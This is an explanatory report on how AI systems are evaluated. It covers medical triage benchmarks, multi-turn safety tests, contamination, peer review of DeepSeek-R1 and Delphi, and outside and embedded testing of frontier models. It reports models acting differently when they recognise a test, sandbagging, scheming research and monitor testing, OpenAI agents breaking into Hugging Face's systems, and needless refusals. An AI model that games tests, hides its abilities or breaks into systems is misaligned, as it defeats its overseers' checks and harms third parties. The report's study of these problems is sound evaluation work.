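Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Counting these would reduce the share of missed emergencies from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the product misses users' emergencies, because the researchers did not choose cases in proportion to how often each emergency occurs.

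Repeating a case 16 times doesn't provide 16 independent cases either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports under-triage in 5.5% of 415 usable responses to 28 psychiatric emergencies. If each response had come from an unrelated case, the range of uncertainty would have been about 3% to 8%. Allowing for the repetition, Weilnhammer and colleagues put it at 1.8% to 15.9%. A rate based on four cases must be even less certain.

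In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) raised a different objection, that Ramaswamy's instructions resembled an exam. The model had to answer with a single letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote their own asthma case and tested each model on it 25 times in each of two formats. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care when it had to pick a letter, but recommended it all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. The number of emergency recommendations rose from 4 to 25 for GPT-5.2 and from 6 to 25 for Gemini 3 Flash. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

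This first study also covered 16 other scenarios. Overall, the models were right 63.6% of the time under exam conditions and 70.1% of the time when they received ordinary patient-style messages and could answer freely. But the two conditions differed in several ways at once, and the scenarios were not Ramaswamy's.

In a second study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues fixed both problems and did not find that free text helped. They gave Ramaswamy's 60 cases to six models and varied the wording separately from the form of the answer. The patient-style wording contained the same facts as the original.

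| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers in the accepted range, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the exam-style instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The bottom row comes close to Ramaswamy's 52%, but much of that figure depends on how the researchers scored the answers. They used two language models to assign each free-text answer an urgency level. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scoring models often rated this as "within 24 to 48 hours". The scale has no level between that and "now", so advice to be seen today fits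 neither well.

These answers were also unfinished. Of the free-text answers to patient-style messages, 60% made emergency care depend on details missing from the message, which a real patient could have supplied, and 37% included a question for the patient.

The reply weakens the 52% figure but doesn't show that ChatGPT Health triages safely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test that product because it wasn't available in their region, so they tested models from OpenAI and two other companies through developer interfaces. They also ran only one of the 16 variants of each case. In Ramaswamy's published data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies in that variant. And because the models wrote a new answer for each format, the second study can't determine whether the format changed the advice or how the judges scored it.

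In the second study, the models did badly in every format on the asthma case that gave no measurements. Even with the exam-style instructions, only 4 of 12 responses recommended the emergency department. Either the models have a real weakness here or the answer key is too strict, and testing more models can't settle which. Ramaswamy and colleagues say no experienced clinician would delay care for the emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed, but a physician on Fraile Navarro's team did not think that going to the emergency department at once was the only defensible answer.

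One of Ramaswamy's findings, which does not depend on the four levels, concerns a banner with a suicide helpline number that ChatGPT Health can display. For a patient who said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results, which did not reduce the danger.

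### What does the score measure?

The triage dispute is largely about construct validity, or whether the test measured the right thing. The letter a model chooses under exam conditions may not match the advice it would give in conversation. The models in Bean's trial could answer medical questions, but participants also needed help working out which details mattered.

The same problem affects tests of whether a model is safe. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) argues that such tests should measure whether a response makes harm more or less likely, instead of measuring a particular ability. Many tests count refusals because they are easy to score. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get full marks on such a test, even though it would leave a person in crisis without help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that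 Anthropic recommends measuring needless refusals as well as harmful answers.

Triage needs a similar pair of measures, since a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency. The 15 chatbots in the psychiatric study missed few emergencies, but in 97% of their mistakes they recommended more urgent care than necessary. Their accuracy across the four levels of urgency ranged from 42.0% to 71.8%. People whom a chatbot repeatedly sends to hospital unnecessarily may start to ignore its advice.

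### One message or a whole conversation?

In a single-turn test, the model gets one message and gives one reply. In the psychiatric study, each message contained every fact the chatbot needed, and half the messages were longer than 560 words. Few people in distress would write that much or include every relevant fact. Weilnhammer and colleagues say the next step is to test chatbots when they have to draw out the facts in conversation.

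A multi-turn test continues for several messages, so it can also catch a model that responds well at first and badly later. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an example from Anthropic's November publication. A user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative, and only the conversation as a whole suggests a plan to defraud lonely people. Anthropic fails a model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in a simulated conversation.

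Getting through a long conversation without a failure is much harder than responding well to a single message. Anthropic reports that three of its Claude 4.5 models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of requests that involved clear risk, and it tests longer conversations separately. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of failing at each reply, independently of the others. It would get through 20 replies without a failure 82% of the time (0.99 to the power of 20), and fail at least once in the other 18% of conversations. Real failures are not independent, and some conversations are far riskier than others, but a model that scores 99% on single messages can still fail in a substantial share of long conversations.

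Developers usually can't recruit people for thousands of long conversations, so another language model often plays the user. The results can then depend on which model plays that part. *FIGS* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to users over several messages, measured sycophancy and one other kind of failure. The rate of sycophancy barely changed when a different model played the user. But when a stronger model played the user, the other failure rate rose from 17% to 42% for one chatbot and by more than 20 percentage points for two others.

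Simulated users may also be too easy to help. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did not predict the failures they saw with real participants. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) tries to make its simulated users more realistic by having them write short messages and reveal information gradually, and five of the project's own experts rated the results. Such ratings can show that a conversation looks natural, but not that a chatbot that does well in it will do well with real people.

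### Faulty and leaked questions

A test can also go wrong because its questions or answer key are faulty. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) describes how Scale, a company that builds benchmarks, reviewed every task in MultiChallenge, its benchmark for long conversations, and revised 54 of them to reduce ambiguity. In some tasks, more than one response could plausibly have been correct. Scale also replaced the language model that marks the answers, which brought the marking more than 5 percentage points closer to human judgments. Earlier comparisons of models on MultiChallenge therefore relied partly on ambiguous questions and a less accurate marker.

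Fraile Navarro's study shows how easily such faults arise. A physician checked the patient-style versions of the 60 cases and found that eight had changed the urgency or content, for instance by softening a warning sign, so the team replaced them. The same physician later reviewed 15 answers that were hard to score and chose a level of care within the benchmark's accepted range for only six. A model that agreed with the physician would have lost marks on the other nine.

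The grader needs checking too. Kumari reports that Anthropic cautions that a language model used as a judge may rate a harmful response as safe because it includes a warning. Such judges may also give higher scores to longer answers and to models from their own developer.

Contamination occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data, so that the model can repeat an answer instead of working it out. Suppose a model was trained on 20 of a test's 100 questions and gets them all right, but answers 60% of the other 80 correctly. It would score 68%, while a user asking a new question could expect only a 60% chance of a correct answer. Anthropic recommends using new and varied questions. Keeping the questions private also helps, though it makes faulty ones harder for outsiders to find.

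### When a model recognizes a test

Language models sometimes detect that they are being tested and respond differently. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite two earlier papers on this, including *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025). Obvious clues include instructions to pick a letter and state a confidence score, and a patient who lists exact symptom durations and laboratory values with their normal ranges.

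If a model is more careful when it detects a test, it will do better on the test than with users, and adding more questions of the same kind won't correct this. A model could also do worse on the test than with users if it treats a patient's message as an exam question and picks a letter when it would otherwise have told the patient to get help. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test whether their results arose because models recognized the test, and the answer format could have produced the same results without such recognition.

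Developers try to remove clues that a conversation is a test. Petri, a free tool from Anthropic, runs automated tests of a model's behavior in invented conversations, and *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes changes that make those conversations more realistic. But realistic tests are hard to write for the same reason that simulated users are hard to build. Messages from real people avoid much of the problem because they look like ordinary use.

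### What would a better test involve?

Bean and colleagues recommend testing with users before any public release in healthcare, and their trial provides most of the design for such a test. Researchers would randomly assign people to the chatbot or whatever they would otherwise use, and let them conduct the whole conversation. The test should use the product the public will get. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* warns against using a developer interface to test risks in a consumer chatbot. Using such an interface is the main limitation of Fraile Navarro's reply.

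Researchers can study how people respond to wrong advice by planting errors in some of the advice, as Qazi's group did. Without planted errors, a chatbot that gives wrong advice in 2% of conversations would produce only about 20 cases in a trial of 1,000 conversations, too few to measure how people respond. The trial also needs plenty of conversations with sound advice, because someone who rejects all advice would avoid the planted errors too.

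With both kinds of conversation, researchers can work out where the losses occur. Let *a* be the share of advice that is right, *f* the share of people who decide correctly after right advice, and *c* the share who decide correctly after wrong advice:

share of correct decisions = *a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Suppose a model's advice is right 90% of the time, and people decide correctly 60% of the time after right advice and 30% of the time after wrong advice. They would make 57% of their decisions correctly. Raising the model's accuracy to 95% would increase this only to 58.5%. If the model's accuracy stayed at 90% but clearer answers led people to decide correctly 75% of the time after right advice, the total would rise to 70.5%. A test of the model alone measures only how often its advice is right, and that figure will be too high if users leave out important details.

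If researchers planted errors in half of a chatbot's conversations, participants would be on their guard and over-reliance would look rarer than it is. Each person should therefore see only a few errors, which means recruiting more people. Researchers also can't give deliberately wrong advice to people who are ill. They have to use invented cases, in which participants have less at stake than patients do, and explain the deception afterwards.

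The smaller the difference a trial has to detect, the more participants it needs. By the usual statistical standards, if each person makes one decision, a trial needs about 390 people in each group to detect a rise in correct decisions from 45% to 55%. Detecting a rise from 45% to 50% takes about 1,560 in each group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Detecting a change in deaths or other rare harms would take far more. Someone also has to write the cases and, if participants answer in their own words, judge the answers.

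Such trials are also slow. Bean's results came out in February 2026, more than a year after the models he tested had been the best available. Weilnhammer and colleagues, by contrast, collected nearly all of their 1,680 chatbot responses in five days. A developer that ran a full trial for every update would have to release updates less often.

Developers could compromise by running cheaper tests on every version and trials with users at intervals. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose one such test, in which the model can ask the patient questions and get answers that researchers wrote in advance. This allows a conversation without a simulated user, which helps because the score might depend on which simulated user is chosen. But nobody can write answers to every question a model might ask, and scripted answers can't show what a patient would do with the advice. Developers could rely on a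 test like this between trials if the versions that score higher on it also lead people to better decisions. Checking that would take trials of several versions, including some that score badly.

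## What does peer review of a model catch, and what does it miss?

A paper about a well-run trial can still be misleading. The authors may leave out an awkward result, describe the model too vaguely for anyone to repeat the test, or claim more than their results support. Peer reviewers are supposed to catch such problems before a journal or conference accepts the paper.

Reviewers usually receive the manuscript, its supplementary material and sometimes a link to the code or data. Each writes a report for the editor, who may reject the paper or ask for changes. The authors then answer the comments and revise, sometimes over several rounds.

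Reviewers rarely run the model. They need special access if the developer keeps it private. A large public model may need more computing power than they have, and repeating the tests could take weeks of unpaid work. They therefore mostly judge the written paper. For example, they can notice that it reports no external validation, but not that someone mislabeled the test images.

Reviewers also miss errors that are visible in the text. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each paper they sent to reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58, or about 29%. Short training courses made little difference to how many errors reviewers found.

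Most papers have more than one reviewer, which helps. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of noticing an error, at least one would notice it 64% of the time (1 − 0.71³). The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. The papers in Schroter's study described ordinary medical trials, but a paper on a medical model may need reviewers who understand both medicine and machine learning, and few people do.

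### What changed in the DeepSeek-R1 paper

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model designed for mathematics and coding, in January 2025, and Nature published a peer-reviewed paper about it that September. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes R1 as apparently the first major language model to go through peer review. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as major, since a leading machine-learning conference accepted OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 in 2020.

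Nature published the reviewers' questions and DeepSeek's answers with the paper, so outsiders can read them. The journal does this automatically for research papers submitted from 16 June 2025; before that, authors could choose (Nature, 2025).

DeepSeek added information about the kinds of data it had used. This was a sensitive subject because press reports in January had suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In the supplementary material, DeepSeek explains that the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, learned from web pages and e-books. Some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models, but DeepSeek says it did not include these answers deliberately.

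The reviewers also asked about R1's safety and whether its training data had included test questions. DeepSeek added a section on how it had tested R1's safety and how R1 compared with rival models. It also described its efforts to keep test questions out of the training data, and reported results on benchmarks that R1 could not have memorized because they appeared after its release.

Finally, DeepSeek toned down language that made R1 sound human. This matters because readers who believe that a model reflects on its answers may think it has already checked them.

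Nature's editorial *Bring us your LLMs* (2025) argues that other developers should also submit their models to peer review. Developers normally publish their own test results and can choose the most flattering ones, whereas reviewers can make them support their claims or drop them. The R1 exchange gives this argument some support. A company can ignore an online critic's question about contamination, but it has to give a reviewer some answer if it wants its paper published.

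Reviewers have less influence over how other people interpret a paper. According to the supplementary material, training R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000. The subtitle of Scientific American's article gives about $300,000 as the cost of making the model, but the article itself explains that DeepSeek had also spent about $6 million on the underlying model.

The review also came late. By the time the paper appeared, R1 had been public for eight months and had been downloaded 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. If the reviewers had found a serious safety problem, DeepSeek could have corrected the paper and released a new version of the model, but it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

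### What the reviewers could not settle

DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so the reviewers could not check this. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer who works at Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure but, based on other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1, thought copying wasn't needed to explain its abilities.

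By May 2025 there were enough of these attempts for a survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The attempts are better evidence about the training method than a reviewer's reading of the manuscript, because they involve training models. But they show only that a developer could get such results without copying, not that DeepSeek did. They were also possible only because DeepSeek had published so much about its method.

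DeepSeek could easily have provided some of the missing information. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university center that studies large AI models, scored DeepSeek zero on disclosing which public datasets it used, how it crawled the web and who licensed data to it. DeepSeek got points for explaining its use of data generated by other models, and the assessors noted that the Nature paper had clarified part of this.

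Other developers also disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores large AI developers, reports that the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New questions and newly included companies, including DeepSeek, may partly explain the fall. Developers tend to publish test results but say much less about their methods or how much the test questions overlap with the training data. Reviewers can ask about both, but only if the developer submits a paper.

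A researcher in AI governance later published a critique of the R1 paper in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, and explained it in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*. The supplementary material gives the number of math problems and the amount of code used in training, but the critic says it does not explain where this data came from, how DeepSeek collected it, or whether it was biased or copyrighted. The critic calls the safety testing very thorough but "static", meaning it cannot show what happens when malicious users keep looking for new ways to attack the model.

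The complaint about data is fair, and Stanford's assessment supports it. The complaint about safety is less fair to the reviewers. DeepSeek tested R1 with a fixed collection of prompts designed to get around its safeguards, but attackers can change their approach when one prompt fails. Reviewers could have asked for a test with live attackers, but they could not have run one by reading the paper.

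Peer review of DeepSeek's R1 did not resolve one reviewer's doubts about the "thought process" that the model prints before an answer. The reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek trained R1 largely by trial and error. The model might make 15 attempts at a math problem, and the training program rewards everything in the attempts that reach the right answer, including detours and dead ends. The printed "thought process" may therefore not show how R1 reached its answer.

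DeepSeek's researchers report that words such as "wait" became more frequent during training and treat this as a sign of self-reflection, but Kambhampati thinks people read too much into such text.

### COVID-19 models

R1 received unusually close scrutiny, so it isn't a good guide to how well peer review works in general. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers wrote hundreds of papers on models that were supposed to help doctors diagnose the disease or predict who would become seriously ill.

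*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) assessed 66 of these models from the first months of the pandemic and judged every one to have a high or unclear risk of bias, meaning that flaws in a study's design or analysis may have distorted its results. For example, some researchers excluded patients who had not yet died or recovered when the study ended. That leaves out people with long illnesses, so the patients in the study no longer resemble those a doctor has to treat.

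Wynants and colleagues kept updating their review of covid-19 prediction models until 2022. The last version covers 606 models for predicting who would catch the disease or how patients would fare. The reviewers rated 545 (90%) at high risk of bias and 29 (5%) at low risk.

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed COVID-19 models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. They read 319 papers in full, set most aside, mainly for poor documentation, and examined the remaining 61 in detail. None of the 61 described a model fit for clinical use, and 47 had only internal validation. In some studies, the patients with COVID-19 were adults and the people without it were children, so a model could do well by telling children from adults.

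An attentive reviewer should notice a comparison between sick adults and healthy children, but only if the paper gives the patients' ages. Roberts and colleagues examined 37 deep-learning papers in detail, and 26 of them did not report the demographics of the groups used for training and testing.

Both reviews included preprints, which are posted online before peer review, and neither counted the bad papers that reviewers rejected and nobody published, so neither is a clean test of peer review. Still, they show that a doctor who searched the literature for a COVID-19 model in those years would mostly have found unreliable ones. Reviewers also approve some bad papers outside a pandemic, and a paper that looks sound can rest on very few cases. The peer-reviewed study of ChatGPT Health, for example, relied on four emergencies.

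### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when a model gets information during training that it should not have, usually from the data later used to test it. The test score then overstates how well the model will do on new cases. Benchmark contamination in language models is one example.

Roberts and colleagues describe a team that trained a model on two public collections of images, then claimed to have validated it externally on a third. The team had not realized that the third collection already included the other two. The training data therefore contained many of the test images, and the model's score was weak evidence of how it would perform at a new hospital. The team's paper named the collections, but to catch the overlap, a reviewer would have needed to know how the third was assembled.

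In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. These are only known cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often leakage occurs. Kapoor and Narayanan sort the errors into eight types, including duplicate records in the training and test data, and inputs that the model should not have been able to use. The first version of Epic's sepsis model had a similar problem because it used antibiotic orders to predict a disease that doctors already suspected.

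Kapoor and Narayanan also tried to reproduce research on predicting civil wars. Papers in peer-reviewed political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models did far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected errors in these papers, the complex models were not substantively better.

They found this by working through the data and rerunning the analysis, which reviewers seldom have time to do. As a quicker safeguard, they propose that authors fill in a "model info sheet" that explains why each type of leakage does not affect their results. The sheet gives reviewers specific claims to question, but it depends on authors understanding their own data. The authors who tested on their training images believed that the test was external.

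### Reporting guidelines

A reporting guideline is a checklist of the information a paper should include. Three matter most for medical models. TRIPOD+AI (2024) updates an older guideline for prediction models, CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomized trials, and TRIPOD-LLM (2025) covers language models.

| Guideline | Studies it covers | Examples of what authors should report |
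|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Building or testing a prediction model | Where the data came from, how the authors handled missing values, how accuracy varied between groups of patients, whether others can get the code |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomized trials of an AI system | Which version they tested, how they chose its inputs, how staff used its outputs, what errors it made |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Language models in healthcare | Which model and version they used, when its training data ended, what prompts they gave it, how they judged its answers |

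Several of these items address problems described earlier, such as results that apply to only one version of a model and over-reliance that accuracy scores can't reveal.

Compliance with reporting checklists varies widely. *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2022) covers 152 papers and reports that the typical paper included only 39% of the items in the original TRIPOD checklist. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines* (Martindale and colleagues, 2024) reports median compliance of 90% across 65 trials. Randomized trials have had reporting checklists since the 1990s, which may explain part of the difference.

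Even so, the trial reports often didn't state the algorithm's version or whether others could access it, which are among the details that matter most for AI. Only 3 of the 52 journals that published the trials explicitly endorsed or required CONSORT-AI.

Roberts and colleagues used a similar checklist for medical imaging, CLAIM, to screen the COVID-19 papers. They excluded 215 of the 254 papers on deep learning for omitting something they considered essential. Of the excluded papers, 61% did not adequately explain how the authors chose the final model. This matters because authors who try 50 versions and report the one with the best test score will usually overstate its accuracy. CLAIM was only a few months old in 2020, so many authors had probably never heard of it.

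A checklist can reveal a weakness without fixing it. A paper that reports testing a model on 30 patients from one hospital has met the requirement to report the size and source of its sample, but someone still has to decide that 30 patients are too few.

### When the public gets the model first

In October 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put a model called Delphi online and posted a preprint about it. Visitors typed in a situation and got a short moral verdict, such as "It's wrong" or "It's okay". The team had trained Delphi on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments. According to the preprint, paid online workers agreed with about 92% of its verdicts in tests.

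The team had named the model Delphi, after the Greek oracle, and its website gave verdicts without reasons, which made it easy to treat Delphi as an oracle. Visitors soon found that the verdicts could be inconsistent. In the New York Times article *Can a Machine Learn Morality?* (2021), Cade Metz describes how the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked whether he should kill one person to save 100 others. Delphi's verdict was that he should. When he changed the number to 101, the verdict was that he should not.

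Delphi's developers, who included Liwei Jiang and Yejin Choi, defended it as a research experiment in predicting how people tend to judge a situation. They did not intend it to give moral advice, and the website later carried a warning against using it that way. They also argued that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, so researchers need to find out how well machines can learn human norms. On this view, a public demonstration is useful because it exposes failures.

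Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to the Delphi project itself in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They argued that crowd workers' opinions can show what those people think but cannot establish what is right, that Delphi's verdicts blurred this difference, and that nobody was clearly accountable for the verdicts. If they are right, more data and higher accuracy would not solve the problem.

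The developers describe Delphi as a predictor of opinion, which answers part of this objection but fits poorly with how the website worked. Whatever the warning said, visitors could not tell what they were getting from "It's wrong," as they could have from "most of the Americans we asked would call this wrong."

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* was peer-reviewed and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, more than three years after the website opened. It describes Delphi as a system trained to predict the moral judgments of participants in the United States, and acknowledges the system's limited cultural awareness and biases. This description is more modest than the preprint's original title, *Delphi: Towards Machine Ethics and Norms*. The reviewers don't deserve all the credit for the change, because the developers had already revised and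 retitled the preprint in 2022, after the public criticism.

Visitors to the website found Delphi's inconsistencies within days, much sooner than a journal could have published a reviewed paper. But people who wanted a real answer saw the same verdicts as those testing it for errors, and few of them probably read the corrected account in 2025. Nobody knows how many acted on those verdicts. The developers could have found many of the same failures by inviting a few hundred testers before opening the website to everyone, though that would not have satisfied critics who thought a machine should not give moral verdicts at all.

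## Who tests frontier models from outside, and what can they see?

Unlike peer reviewers, who judge what a developer has written about a model, outside evaluators test the model itself. A few government institutes and private research groups do most of this testing for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They look mainly for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for misbehavior, such as deceiving the people who supervise the model.

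### The evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, how well their safeguards work, and whether people could lose control of them. Its American counterpart is a center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), renamed from CAISI to CAISSI in 2026. It focuses on national security risks and has also compared Chinese models with American ones.

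METR, a non-profit in California, studies how much models can do without human help. Its best-known measure is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Other groups are more specialized, such as SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of virology.

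Developers often have several of these groups test one model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists the two government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the company Pattern Labs as outside testers. OpenAI gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidate.

In November 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, launched the first AI testing program run by an American state. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, a center at Binghamton University will run it, with contributions from more than 80 scientists and computing power from a $500 million public-private partnership. The center will test advanced systems and advise public officials, but it can study only what companies make public. From January 2027 a state law will require companies to disclose more, but it won't give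 the center access to their unreleased models.

### From the public interface to internal records

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. Each level covers both what evaluators can do with a model and what the developer tells them about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be enough |
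|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words | Substantial | A model with much greater abilities than the last |
| AL3, "white-box" | Examine all the internal workings and train the model further | Comprehensive | A leap in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

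Evaluators who have only the public product have less access than any of the three levels provides. If a chatbot refuses a question about a dangerous virus, they can't tell whether it couldn't answer or a safeguard blocked the answer. Because safeguards can fail, some developers let evaluators test a version without the usual refusals, under strict security, to measure the underlying ability.

A poor test result is also ambiguous when a model might be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that several organizations could read GPT-5's written reasoning, partly to look for this. The reasoning helps, but it may not show how the model reached its answer, a doubt Kambhampati also raised about DeepSeek's R1.

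Evaluators can answer other questions only with the developer's records. An evaluator who sees only a model's published scores can't tell whether the developer ran a test once or ten times and kept the best result. Testing the model also can't show whether staff respond when a monitoring system flags something.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It proposes placing outside evaluators within the company with the same access as employees. Apollo was preparing to do this kind of work, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its point about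 timing is sound, because a test just before release comes too late to prevent harm from a model that the company already uses internally.

Outside testers don't need a developer's permission to examine the internal workings of public models such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organization's evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as having had no company involvement. But downloading a model doesn't reveal its training data or the tests its developer chose not to publish.

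Charnock and colleagues list the main reasons for developers to limit evaluators' access. Evaluators could leak trade secrets, or details of safeguards that would help an attacker. Those who work with several developers might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising evaluators takes staff time, and longer tests can delay a release.

Other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and logs of who opened which file. Charnock and colleagues think such measures would probably be enough. They may be right about documents, but some of the technical tools for studying a model without exposing it are still too inefficient for evaluators to use on a large scale.

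### How long do evaluators get?

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects testing periods from developers' system cards and evaluators' reports. A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model and what safeguards it added.

| Model | Evaluator | Testing period |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Most of the work took one week |
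| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | Access began seven days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | Eight days, for two early versions |

Charnock and colleagues estimate that the British institute and Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest of the possible time frames they survey exceed 20 working days, about twice as long as METR had for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

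In a week, an evaluator can learn a good deal from a ready-made test but has little time to design a new one for an unfamiliar ability, or to find out whether a surprising result came from the model or from a fault in the test. The British institute also received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and any later change to the model could have made the institute's results less accurate.

The number of tests also limits what evaluators can conclude. A model that fails in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing all of 300 independent tests (0.99 to the power of 300). A clean result on 300 tests is therefore fairly strong evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but weak evidence that it is below 0.1%. Equally strong evidence for the lower rate would require about 3,000 tests with no failures. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would still fail about 1,000 times in a million conversations.

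Users may not see the results of outside testing until after a model is released. METR's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is dated April 4, 2025, more than a month after the model came out.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first "embedded" assessors, each with a different task.

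| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models during training, to help find and correct unwanted behavior |
| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run based on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), and test the systems that monitor for it |
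| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors will get some of the resources its own researchers use. Depending on the assessment, these include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, which is much more access than a week with a finished model would give.

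The terms differ between assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, that covers a handful of models, at least one of them for internal use only. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

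METR will set its own priorities, but only within one training run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote where OpenAI acknowledges that this arrangement is narrower than METR's proposal. In October, METR had said evaluators should ideally have much the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

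Outside evaluators also have restricted access to staff. OpenAI approves in advance the employees whom Apollo's team can talk to freely, and if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects to this in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that employees help evaluators find their blind spots and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. An employee who knows that a safeguard often fails may be unwilling to say so if Apollo must first tell OpenAI about the conversation.

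OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomes the program and considers the assessors credible, but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's promise.

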